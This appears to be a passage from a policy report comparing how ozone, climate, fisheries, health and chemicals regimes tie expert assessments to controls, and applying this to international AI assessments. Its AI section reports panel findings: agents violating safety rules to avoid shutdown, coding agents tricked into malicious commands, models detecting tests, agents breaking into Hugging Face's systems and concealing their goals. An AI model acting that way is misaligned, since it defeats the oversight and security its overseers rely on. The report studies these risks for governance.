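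The first stocktake ended in Dubai in December 2023. The IPCC (2025) says that its latest synthesis report, completed that March, gave the process direct scientific input. The final decision repeated the IPCC's estimate that greenhouse gas emissions would have to fall by 43 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030, and by 60 per cent by 2035, to limit warming to 1.5°C. It also called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels". Civillini (2024) notes in *IPCC's input into key UN climate review at risk* that this was the first time governments had agreed on such language.

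The next national targets hardly improved the outlook. bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), an opinion article by a long-time IPCC contributor, cites UNEP's estimate that fully implementing current pledges would limit warming this century to 2.6°C, up from 2.3 to 2.5°C in the previous year's estimate. The American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and revised emissions data explain much of the increase.

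Courts may give IPCC findings more force than the climate conferences have. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that governments' freedom to choose their Paris targets has limits, and it relied on IPCC reports as the best available science. Its opinion is not binding, and a court cannot rewrite a country's target the way an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol rewrites its CFC limit. But a national judge could use the opinion and an IPCC report to find that a government's target is too weak.

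### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The second stocktake is due to conclude at the COP in November 2028. The convention's Parties have asked the IPCC to align its work with the stocktake, but they cannot set the panel's deadlines. In 2017 the IPCC considered three ways to fit its seven-year cycle to a five-year stocktake: shortening the cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with an update halfway, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake. According to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), the group that studied these options ended in deadlock.

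The problem returned in January 2024, when governments first failed to agree on dates for the three main reports of the seventh assessment. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the group on physical science, told Reuters that they normally approve such timetables in "a matter of minutes" (*Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026)). Four more meetings failed. At the sixth, in Addis Ababa in October 2026, delegates narrowed seven proposals to four:

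| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, so even under the fastest of these options, two of the three reports would come too late for the experts' discussions, though in time for the ministers' meeting. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three by April, but few governments still thought this possible.

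Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus supported publishing the last two reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). India and Kenya have argued that a tighter schedule would shut out scientists from poorer countries, who have less time for unpaid work and find it harder to publish research before the cut-off date. Russia's economy ministry told Reuters that tying the reports to UN negotiations would threaten the IPCC's independence. Ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island countries replied in a letter that separating the policy cycle from the evidence would undermine the global effort, according to AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026).

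The concern about participation is real, but governments are not split between rich and poor over the schedule. The group of least developed countries wants the reports in time for the stocktake, and Zambia suggested that developing countries could take part on the faster schedule if reviews did not overlap and they received more support. Several governments that want more time export or burn large amounts of fossil fuel. Lisa Schipper, an IPCC editor, told Reuters that some of them were using the debate as a "stalling tactic".

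Governments at the Addis Ababa meeting also failed to agree on a budget, which left the IPCC in a "serious funding crisis", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). They resumed the session online in December and approved the 2027 budget on 4 December, but postponed the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027 (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). Vautard called the IPCC's announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the IPCC would continue its work under very difficult conditions. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed on the dates by the end of 2026. If he was right, at least one report will come too late for the second stocktake.

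The Montreal Protocol guards against this kind of delay by setting fixed deadlines for its panels. A government that dislikes the likely findings can still oppose a new limit, but it can't easily delay the evidence.

### The American withdrawal

The United States was the IPCC's biggest funder until January 2026, when President Trump ordered its withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and the climate convention. Pulver writes in *Trump withdraws US from 66 international organizations and treaties* that his administration had already told federal employees not to take part in the next IPCC report.

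The United States could leave the IPCC easily because no treaty binds its members, but the convention is harder to leave. Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg (2026), in *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*, describe it as a legal grey area whether a president alone can withdraw from the convention, since the Senate approved ratification in 1992. Under the convention's terms, withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and is due to leave the convention in 2027. In December 2026 it was therefore outside the Paris Agreement but still formally a Party to the convention.

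The United States left the convention even though the convention did not require it to meet any emissions limit. Weak obligations are therefore not always enough to keep a reluctant government in a treaty. The same government would probably not have accepted a rule that let other countries tighten its limits by vote.

### Design or difficulty?

The ozone and climate systems differ in their rules and in the problems they address.

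| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Legal link | Parties must review controls at least every four years with reports from their own panels, and can adjust limits only on the basis of that review | Parties take stock every five years using the best available science, which informs targets they set themselves |
| Power to change controls without ratification | Yes, for listed chemicals, and the change binds all Parties | Each Party can revise its own Paris target, but not another's |
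| Feasibility assessed substance by substance | Yes, and separately for each main use | No. The IPCC assesses options by sector, mostly at a global scale |
| Number of producers | Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production | Coal, oil and gas producers in dozens of countries, many of them state-owned, and billions of users |
| Cost of control | First half of CFC cuts at little or no net cost. Substitutes cost more, but were a small part of the price of most products | Changes to energy, transport, industry and farming, and lost income for fossil fuel exporters |

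In 2024 governments set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change, more than a thousand times what the Montreal Protocol's fund will provide each year from 2027 to 2029. The cost of cutting emissions is less daunting as a share of the world economy. The IPCC's 2022 mitigation report estimated that keeping warming below 2°C would reduce world output in 2050 by 1.3 to 2.7 per cent, before counting the damage avoided. But this is a global average, and a country that depends on oil exports could lose more.

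Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) offer a partial test of the effect of treaty design, because both the climate and ozone treaties cover them. The Kyoto Protocol included HFCs in a basket of six gases, so an industrialised country could meet its target by cutting other gases, and developing countries had no limits. The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol gave every group of countries its own schedule for HFCs. The ozone treaty thus produced much more specific obligations for the same gases, which is good evidence that design matters. Yet HFCs also resemble CFCs more than they resemble carbon dioxide, since relatively few companies make them and substitutes exist for many uses.

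However, the institutions that had handled CFCs and HFCs could not agree in July 2026 to control nitrous oxide, which also warms the climate. They had already struggled with methyl bromide.

The two explanations overlap, because governments choose the rules. States that expected climate limits to be costly insisted on consensus and on consent to their own targets. If negotiators had copied the Montreal adjustment procedure into the climate convention, the largest emitters would probably have refused to join. The difficulty of the problem therefore explains most of the gap, including much of the weak design. Better rules could still have helped in smaller ways. A fixed reporting date would have avoided the timetable dispute, and a panel like TEAP could have told negotiators when steelmakers or airlines could realistically change their methods. Parson has recommended applying TEAP's method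 to climate change.

### Does distance protect the IPCC?

There is a reasonable case for keeping the IPCC out of policy decisions. Its findings are influential because governments that strongly oppose each other's policies, such as those of Saudi Arabia and the Marshall Islands, have accepted them. They could do so partly because accepting the findings committed them to little. If a higher estimate of future warming automatically lowered every country's emissions limit, governments would have a strong reason to nominate sympathetic authors and contest each number in the summary. Scientists might also soften or strengthen a finding to influence the limits it would trigger.

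Mistakes would also matter more if IPCC reports automatically changed countries' obligations. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The error embarrassed the panel and contributed to the decision in 2010 to commission an outside review of its procedures. But no country's obligations had depended on the claim, so the IPCC could correct it without undoing any legal change.

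The timetable dispute weakens this case, since governments have politicised the IPCC's work even though its reports have no direct legal effect. Russia defends delay on grounds of independence, but the panel is hardly independent if a few of its members can hold up publication. The ozone panels have a closer legal link to decisions, yet governments interfere less with their text because they do not approve it and they keep the final decision. Experts seem to be protected when they control their own wording and deadlines and governments keep some discretion afterwards. An automatic rule would remove that discretion, so the IPCC's experience is a better argument against automatic rules than against legal links in general.

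Proposals for AI bodies do not always distinguish the IPCC model from the Montreal Protocol's. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) names both the IPCC and UNEP's Scientific Assessment Panel as precedents for a commission that would build expert consensus on advanced AI, and lists politicisation among the commission's main challenges. A commission on the IPCC model would let governments negotiate the summary of its findings, so an AI company's home government could soften a warning before any treaty body considered it.

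## Has any law or agreement let an assessment act without a fresh political vote?

Fisheries agreements come closest. Several of the international commissions that manage tuna and other sea fish have agreed formulas, called harvest control rules, that turn scientists' estimates of a stock into a catch limit. Governments negotiate the formula years ahead, so they have much less to argue about each time a new limit is due. They still have to adopt each limit, but they have already promised to use the one the formula produces.

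The idea came partly from the southern bluefin tuna commission (CCSBT), which failed for almost a decade to agree on a catch limit because its stock assessments were so uncertain, according to *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010). Each government could favour the estimate that suited its fleet. In 2002 the members began work on a rule for setting the limit, which they would accept before they knew what limits it would produce. They began using one in 2011.

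### How the albacore formula works

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) adopted its first harvest control rule in 2017, for albacore in the North Atlantic, as ICCAT's *NALB MSE* recounts. Albacore is a fairly small tuna that Spanish, French and Irish boats catch mainly in and around the Bay of Biscay. The long-term version of the rule, which ICCAT (2021) published in full, starts from three estimates that scientists make every three years:

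- B, the current weight of the stock
- BMSY, the weight at which the stock can supply the largest catch year after year
- FMSY, the share of the stock that boats would take each year to get that catch

The commission then fixed the remaining parameters itself:

| Parameter | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | BMSY | At or above this weight, boats may fish at the target rate |
| Limit | 0.4 × BMSY | At or below this weight, only minimal fishing may continue |
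| Target rate | 0.8 × FMSY | Leaves a margin below the theoretical maximum |
| Minimum rate | 0.1 × FMSY | Allows a small catch so that scientists can monitor the stock |
| Maximum catch | 50,000 tonnes | Protects the stock if the assessment is wrong |
| Maximum change | Up 25% or down 20% | Keeps catches stable, but applies only at or above the threshold |

The catch limit depends on where the stock stands:

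At or above the threshold: 0.8 × FMSY × B

Between the limit and the threshold: (−0.367 + 1.167 × B/BMSY) × FMSY × B

At or below the limit: 0.1 × FMSY × B

The middle formula lowers the fishing rate in a straight line from 0.8 of FMSY at the threshold to 0.1 at the limit.

In 2023 the stock was healthy. ICCAT scientists estimated its weight at 519,799 tonnes and FMSY at 0.115, so the formula gives 0.8 × 0.115 × 519,799, or about 47,800 tonnes. With unrounded figures they got 47,673.9 tonnes. The previous limit was 37,801 tonnes and could rise by no more than 25 per cent, so the new limit was 47,251 tonnes.

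Suppose BMSY is 400,000 tonnes (an invented round figure) and a depleted stock has shrunk to 240,000 tonnes, or 0.6 of BMSY. The bracket in the middle formula is then −0.367 + 1.167 × 0.6 = 0.333, and the catch limit is 0.333 × 0.115 × 240,000, or about 9,200 tonnes. The stock is just over half smaller than in the healthy case, but the catch limit is four-fifths smaller, because boats must take a smaller share of a smaller stock. The 20 per cent brake doesn't reduce this cut, since it applies only to a healthy stock. If the stock fell to 140,000 tonnes, below the stock limit, boats could catch only 1,610 tonnes. The commission would also have to take "severe management actions" at once and could not consider reopening the fishery until the stock had very probably recovered past that limit.

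Before the commission chose these values, its scientists tested versions of the rule on computer models of the stock, a method called management strategy evaluation. In each run, simulated scientists receive imperfect data, estimate the stock and apply the rule. A simulated fleet then fishes, and the cycle repeats over decades. The commission wanted at least a 60 per cent chance that the stock would be neither depleted nor overfished. Fishing at the full FMSY also passed this test, but it left the stock between the limit and the threshold more often and produced only slightly larger catches in the long run. Governments could therefore compare the consequences of each rule before committing to one.

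### When the formula no longer fits

A rule tested in this way is reliable only under conditions like those in the simulations, so the scientific committee checks every year for "exceptional circumstances". These arise when the stock is in a state that the simulations did not cover, important data are missing or unreliable, or boats have caught too much. Most of the checks are numerical. Catch rates outside the middle 95 per cent of the simulated values count as a warning, as does a total catch more than 20 per cent over the limit, or a two-year gap in updates to two of the five series of catch rates.

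The formula stays in force after a warning while the scientists decide whether the problem makes the result unusable. If it does, they advise the commission on alternatives. The commission must then cut the limit by 20 per cent for the following year, unless the scientists see a sufficient scientific basis for doing something else. A cut from 47,251 tonnes would return the limit to 37,801 and cancel the whole 2023 increase. Since missing data can lead to a smaller catch, fleets have a reason to keep reporting.

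Governments that dislike a result can also use an exception to avoid it. The southern bluefin tuna commission (CCSBT) tried to prevent this. Its *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* limits exceptional circumstances to cases where the formula's result would be highly risky or highly inappropriate, and rules out "tinkering" with the number.

### Whether governments adopt the result

Under the 2021 albacore text, the commission "shall adopt" a limit based on the procedure. ICCAT (2023) uses similar wording for Atlantic bluefin tuna, and the CCSBT receives its formula's result "for decision". All three cases therefore still require a political decision. The albacore text does not put the calculated limit into effect if the members fail to adopt it, so a deadlocked meeting would produce no new limit.

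The albacore commission has kept its promise so far. ICCAT (2023) adopted the 47,251 tonnes for 2024 to 2026 and divided them among the members, a step the formula does not cover. The members raised every share in proportion but added that this set no precedent, so they could renegotiate the shares next time. In November 2026 they raised the total to 50,000 tonnes a year until 2029, the most that the plan allows, according to Orain's *El Gobierno Vasco valora positivamente el aumento de de cuotas de Bonito* (2026). ICCAT calls its decisions recommendations, but they are binding, as the American fisheries agency NMFS notes when it writes them into US quotas. A member can opt out of one by formally objecting within the period set by ICCAT's convention.

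The members made less progress in 2023 on stocks without a formula. NOAA Fisheries reports that after years of trying to agree on new measures for tropical tunas, they only extended the existing limits at the same meeting. They also postponed adopting a formula for North Atlantic swordfish because the scientific advice was late.

This comparison makes the albacore rule look better than it should, because the stock was plentiful and the rule kept giving governments more fish to share out. It raised the catch limit in 2020 and again in 2023, when the cap on increases meant that every version of the formula under discussion produced the same limit. Boats caught only 28,212 of the 37,801 tonnes permitted in 2023.

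A better test came in September 2026, when the formula for Greenland halibut in the northwest Atlantic produced a cut of about 3 per cent in the catch limit. The fleet objected that it was seeing enough fish to justify a much higher limit, but governments adopted the cut anyway, according to Europa Press' *La reunión de la NAFO termina con recortes para 2027*. Governments can also accept lower limits without a formula, and at the same meeting they made far larger cuts to one stock of cod (19 per cent) and one of redfish (almost 23 per cent). But the fishing industry welcomed the meeting's overall result because governments had generally chosen the highest catches that the scientists' advice allowed, an option they don't have when a formula gives a single number.

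### A regulator that must act on its own finding

The US Clean Air Act requires no fresh political vote to speed up the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals. Under Section 606, which Congress added in 1990, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must phase them out faster than the statute's timetable if its head determines from credible current science that a faster schedule "may be necessary" to protect health and the environment. The Act expressly allows the agency to use Montreal Protocol assessments for this. The EPA must also do so if substitutes have made a faster schedule practicable or if the Parties to the Protocol have adopted one.

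One ground is enough, so the EPA could be required to speed up a phase-out because industry had found a good substitute, even if the science had not changed. Anyone can petition for a faster schedule. The EPA must answer within 180 days and explain any refusal publicly in writing. If it agrees, it has a year to issue the rules. By contrast, a government can ignore an assessment under the Protocol by letting a meeting end without a proposal.

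The assessment still doesn't bind the EPA. The agency's head decides whether the evidence meets the test, and the section contains no formula for the new dates. It is also hard to tell what the scientific ground achieved by itself. Environmental groups petitioned in the early 1990s and the EPA issued a faster schedule in December 1993, but by then President Bush had brought forward the American deadline and the Parties had agreed on theirs in Copenhagen.

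A neighbouring provision, section 602, is closer to an automatic rule. The EPA must put any chemical with an ozone depletion potential of 0.2 or more on the list of the most harmful substances, and production must then end within about seven years. Scientists estimated that methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, was well above that threshold. The agency listed it in 1993 and set an end date of 2001, although the Protocol then required only a freeze. No politician had to vote for this, but farmers who depended on the gas objected, and in 1998 Congress postponed the date to 2005 to match the Protocol.

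### An emergency that one official can declare

The World Health Organization (WHO) has a procedure that is faster but has a weaker effect. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement that governments revised in 2005, WHO's Director-General alone decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease and potentially require a coordinated response. The Director-General must consult a committee of experts and the country where the outbreak began, but neither can veto the decision.

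The committee's advice influences the Director-General but does not bind him. In January 2020 the committee split over whether the new coronavirus was an emergency, and he waited to declare one until it met again a week later and agreed. In July 2022 another committee could not reach consensus on mpox, and he declared an emergency anyway.

Once WHO's Director-General has declared an international public health emergency, he must issue temporary recommendations, which expire after three months unless he renews them. The International Health Regulations define these as non-binding advice. In January 2020 WHO advised against restricting travel and trade, and many governments closed their borders regardless. A government that goes further than WHO recommends, and significantly disrupts international traffic, must explain its public health reasons to WHO, but it needs no permission. Amendments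 that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but left the recommendations non-binding. Governments probably accept that one official can declare an emergency because the declaration imposes so few legal obligations on them.

### Chemicals that a committee recommends for control

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that break down slowly, build up in animals and travel long distances. Any Party can propose adding a chemical. A review committee of 31 government-designated experts first checks the proposal against numerical criteria, such as a half-life of more than two months in water or six months in soil. It then assesses whether the chemical is likely to cause enough harm far from its source to warrant global action. If so, it considers which controls are possible and what they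 would cost. Unlike the Montreal Protocol's technology panel, the committee then recommends a policy.

The Parties must take "due account" of the recommendation and decide in a precautionary manner, but they may refuse. They normally act by consensus, and if that fails, three-quarters of those voting can list a chemical. They first voted in 2015, when they listed the wood preservative pentachlorophenol over India's opposition. The related Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals requires consensus for a listing, and a few governments have blocked chrysotile asbestos since 2006 even though the expert committee found that it met the criteria. The two committees do similar work, so the voting rule explains much of the difference in outcomes.

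Under the Stockholm Convention, the Parties vote on whether to list a chemical. The listing then binds each Party a year after the official notice unless that Party objects in writing, as a government that lost the vote can do. This makes it easier to add a chemical than under the Montreal Protocol, where every addition needs ratification. Some Parties, however, declared when they joined the Stockholm Convention that they would have to ratify each listing separately.

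### What the strongest rules have in common

The cases fit the four strengths of trigger only roughly, because several combine a strong rule at one stage with a weak one at another:

| Case | What the finding requires | If nobody acts on it | Nearest strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albacore formula | The commission must adopt the calculated limit | No new limit takes effect | Automatic rule for the amount, legal precondition for its adoption |
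| Clean Air Act, section 606 | The EPA must issue a faster schedule | The old schedule stays, but anyone can petition | Default rule, once the EPA has made the finding |
| Clean Air Act, section 602 | The EPA must list the chemical, and production must end | The chemical stays unlisted | Automatic rule, until Congress changes the law |
| WHO emergency | The Director-General must issue recommendations | Governments' duties stay the same | Below a review duty, since no control is at stake |
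| Stockholm Convention | The Parties must decide whether to list the chemical | The chemical stays unlisted | Legal precondition |

The albacore formula and section 602 both depend on a quantity that scientists can estimate, though the estimate need not be precise. The 95 per cent range for the weight of the albacore stock in 2021 ran from 462,465 to 608,819 tonnes, which would put the formula's result between about 42,500 and 56,000 tonnes before the caps are applied. ICCAT avoids disputes over which value to use by always using the median.

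Scientists still have to judge which data to use. The assessment meeting described by ICCAT (2023) left out one year of Japanese catch rates and one year of Venezuelan catch rates, the latter because sampling had been poor. The southern bluefin commission left less room for such choices by running its formula on just three monitoring series and keeping it separate from the full stock assessment. One of the firmest rules in fisheries therefore responds directly to measurements rather than to an assessment. This makes the rule dependent on a few sources of data, and when an aerial survey of young fish ended in 2017, the commission had to design a new formula.

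Repetition also helps governments accept results they dislike, because a three-year limit that turns out too high or too low will soon come up for correction. Repeated use lets scientists simulate the same cycle many times and see how errors build up. Even a small change to the cycle can take a rule outside what they have tested. In talks on Pacific bluefin tuna in 2026, scientists advising the WCPFC, the commission for the western and central Pacific, warned that nobody had simulated the newly proposed rules with two-year limits, because all the earlier versions had assumed three. At the related WCPFC negotiations, the campaign group Pew urged governments to accept any future cuts the interim rule produced and not to change its elements ad hoc.

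Pew had reason to worry, because governments have mostly kept to these formulas when little was at stake. The halibut cut was only 3 per cent, whereas the albacore rule would impose a four-fifths cut on a depleted stock. Methyl bromide shows what can happen to an automatic rule when an industry stands to lose a product it depends on. The near-closure of the albacore fishery below the limit is the part of the rule most like a halt, but the stock has never been close to that level since the rule began, so nobody knows whether the commission would vote for a near-closure.

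## Which international AI assessments exist, and what must governments do with them?

Governments set up two international AI assessments, the International AI Safety Report and a UN scientific panel, before they had agreed on any limit that an assessment could change. Fisheries formulas and phase-out schedules, by contrast, tie a finding to a control that already exists.

### A report that began at a summit

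Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific report on the most advanced AI. As host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. The UK government (2025) agreed to provide the secretariat, within its AI Safety Institute, until the participating countries found a long-term international home for the report.

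An interim version came out in May 2024, before the next summit, in Seoul. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, before the summit in Paris. A year was a long wait between editions, so the authors published two short updates in October and November 2025, on new capabilities and on safeguards. The second full edition appeared in February 2026, shortly before a summit in New Delhi.

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research, and its chair has "ultimate responsibility" for it, according to the interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), credits more than 100 experts as contributors. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, each nominated one person to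 an advisory panel. These nominees could comment, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Governments therefore could not negotiate the wording, whereas they do negotiate the wording of IPCC summaries.

This arrangement protects the text, but it also lets a government "back" the report without accepting anything in it, since backing amounts to nominating an adviser. *TIME* reported that the United States declined to support the new edition in 2026 after supporting the previous one, while China and Britain continued their support.

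### How the UN panel came about

The UN General Assembly created its own panel on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), establishes the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and others can discuss that evidence.

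The resolution limits the panel to non-military AI and to "synthesizing and analysing existing research", so the panel is not meant to run its own tests on AI models. It must give governments one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may add shorter thematic briefs when it sees a need.

The ban on prescribing policy is a minor obstacle to a halt, since the Montreal Protocol's technology panel, TEAP, works under a similar rule. The military exclusion is more serious. The AI panel interprets it as also covering chemical and biological misuse of AI, to the extent that this concerns the military. Governments considering a halt would want to know whether a rival's armed forces could continue the same work under another name, but the exclusion would prevent the AI panel from telling them.

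The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three years in a personal capacity. According to its *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call in autumn 2025. The Secretary-General chose 40 of them and submitted the list to the General Assembly. He had to balance regions and sexes, could pick no more than two people from any country or employer, and could not pick UN staff. Candidates had to declare conflicts of interest, and members must continue to do so. Governments could nominate people, but the Secretary-General only had to give their nominations "due consideration", whereas nobody can join TEAP without a government's nomination.

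The consensus of August 2025 broke down in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the members. 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. According to the Inquirer, she also called the selection "nontransparent". António Guterres, then Secretary-General, replied that three UN bodies had reviewed the candidates independently. Despite the US vote, two Americans sit on the panel, the same number as from China and from Germany.

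Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific assessment bodies must maintain a fragile balance between governments, which want assessments that take account of political realities, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence. He argues that a body that fails to do so loses authority. Most of the world's governments support the UN panel, but the United States, the country that matters most for frontier AI, voted against its membership.

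The panel also lacks secure funding. The resolution directs the UN to support it from existing resources and invites donations. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation, paid for much of the support for its first report.

### What the panel has found, and how firmly

The panel first met in March 2026, elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Ressa told reporters that the members had written it in about a month and a half. She described its contents as "the minimum we all agree on". The panel claims less in the report itself, which it says rests on a "broad consensus" and does not require any member to endorse every point (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). A government that disliked a sentence could therefore ask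 how many of the 40 members supported it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* contains findings that bear on a halt. It states as a present fact that AI development is "already exceeding risk mitigation and governance capacity". On its web page for the report, the panel's central warning is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace" with the growth of AI's capabilities.

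Progress in capabilities has been measured, but there is no comparable measure for safeguards. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. One study found that the length of software task that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. For safeguards, the panel relies on examples, such as an experiment in which attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts. It also notes that companies design most of the safety tests of their own models, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. This is good evidence that safeguards are inadequate, but it doesn't show how far behind they are or whether the gap is growing at a steady rate.

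The second finding is more tentative. Policymakers face what the panel calls an evidence dilemma, in which they need evidence to decide, but by the time they have it, "it might be too late". The panel cites the International AI Safety Report for this idea, so the two assessments should not count as independent support for it, particularly as Bengio leads both. Elsewhere the panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and suggests better tests, closer study of models' internal workings and monitoring after release. The dilemma is a reason to agree on a response in advance, though it does not show that the danger has arrived.

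The panel states firmly that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own towards a goal) will follow instructions, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. It also states firmly that agents have already broken instructions, including in laboratory experiments where systems violated safety rules to avoid being shut down. It is more cautious about the consequences, saying that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" without giving a probability or date. For one of its statements about missing control methods, the panel cites only a theoretical paper from 2015. The problem is evidently an old one, and the lack of a guarantee cannot by itself show when a halt becomes necessary.

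The panel went further in September, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release for the panel's first thematic brief, Bengio says that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now come together in a real system. Humans could lose control of an AI system if it has a goal its developers did not intend, can pursue that goal and works in a setting that does not stop it.

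The brief's immediate lesson is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious concern it raises is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable either. Governments could cite the brief to justify either halting development or continuing it with tighter network security.

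### What governments must do with the reports

Governments have no legal duty to do anything with the International AI Safety Report, and they have almost no duties towards the UN panel. The panel's co-chairs may update the General Assembly and hear its members' views up to twice a year. The panel also presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, which meets for at most two days a year.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel presented its findings, and Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as four priorities, according to IISD. The Dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce, so it cannot turn a red line into a rule. Its formal product is a summary by its co-chairs.

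The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, should produce slightly more. Its co-chairs must consult governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. They must take into account the summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders, but the resolution doesn't specifically mention the panel's reports. The common understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement from which the panel arose. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel continues. The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in time for the New York meeting, so governments will consider its future soon after reading its findings.

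| | Ozone panels | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol | Agreement at the Bletchley summit | General Assembly resolution |
| Governments' part in choosing people | Parties nominate and appoint TEAP's members | Nominate advisers to the authors | Appoint the members from the Secretary-General's list |
| Final say over the text | Experts | Experts | Experts |
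| What governments must do | Review the controls at least every four years | Nothing | Give the panel a hearing |
| Controls they can change as a result | Limits on listed chemicals | None | None |

Neither AI assessment creates even a duty to review controls, the weakest of the four kinds of trigger, because no controls exist.

At the July launch, one reporter asked the co-chairs why the panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. Another said that decades of describing climate change without recommending anything had not worked. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, and that the politics belonged in the Dialogue.

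His case against recommendations is reasonable, but TEAP's example shows that it doesn't apply to legal consequences. No treaty yet obliges governments to review AI controls in light of reports by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but a future one could do so without changing what the panel's members write. The panel says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States".

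Guterres tried to start work on one of the missing pieces before he left office. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, he asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The call he announced at the close of the meeting was only for them to "begin discussions", as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. He added that the aim was not to stop innovation. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) lists more modest goals for the summit, including comparable assessments, common terminology and shared lessons from serious incidents. Comparable assessments would help with a halt, because governments can hardly act together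 on a test result that each measures differently.

### The national institutes and the US-China dialogue

Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit. In 2024, ten members, including Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, formed an international network. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members test the same models in joint exercises and compare their methods.

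Unlike the UN panel, these institutes can examine a model directly and report within weeks, but their access depends largely on the developers. The UN panel observes that government experts mostly receive the test data that companies choose to share, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It describes the network, along with standards bodies and the AI summits, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". China does not belong to the network, so if a halt depended on the network's results, Chinese developers would have to stop work because of tests that their government had no part in.

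That would be hard to accept for a country whose participation is essential. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15 per cent. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that in September 2026 they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on a further dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement used "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

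An incident channel could give each side early notice of a problem in the other's laboratories, but it would not show whether the notice was complete or whether the incident was serious enough to justify a halt. Two governments that distrust each other might accept an outside panel's answers more readily than each other's, but the United States has so far moved away from both available panels.

### Who could answer TEAP's question?

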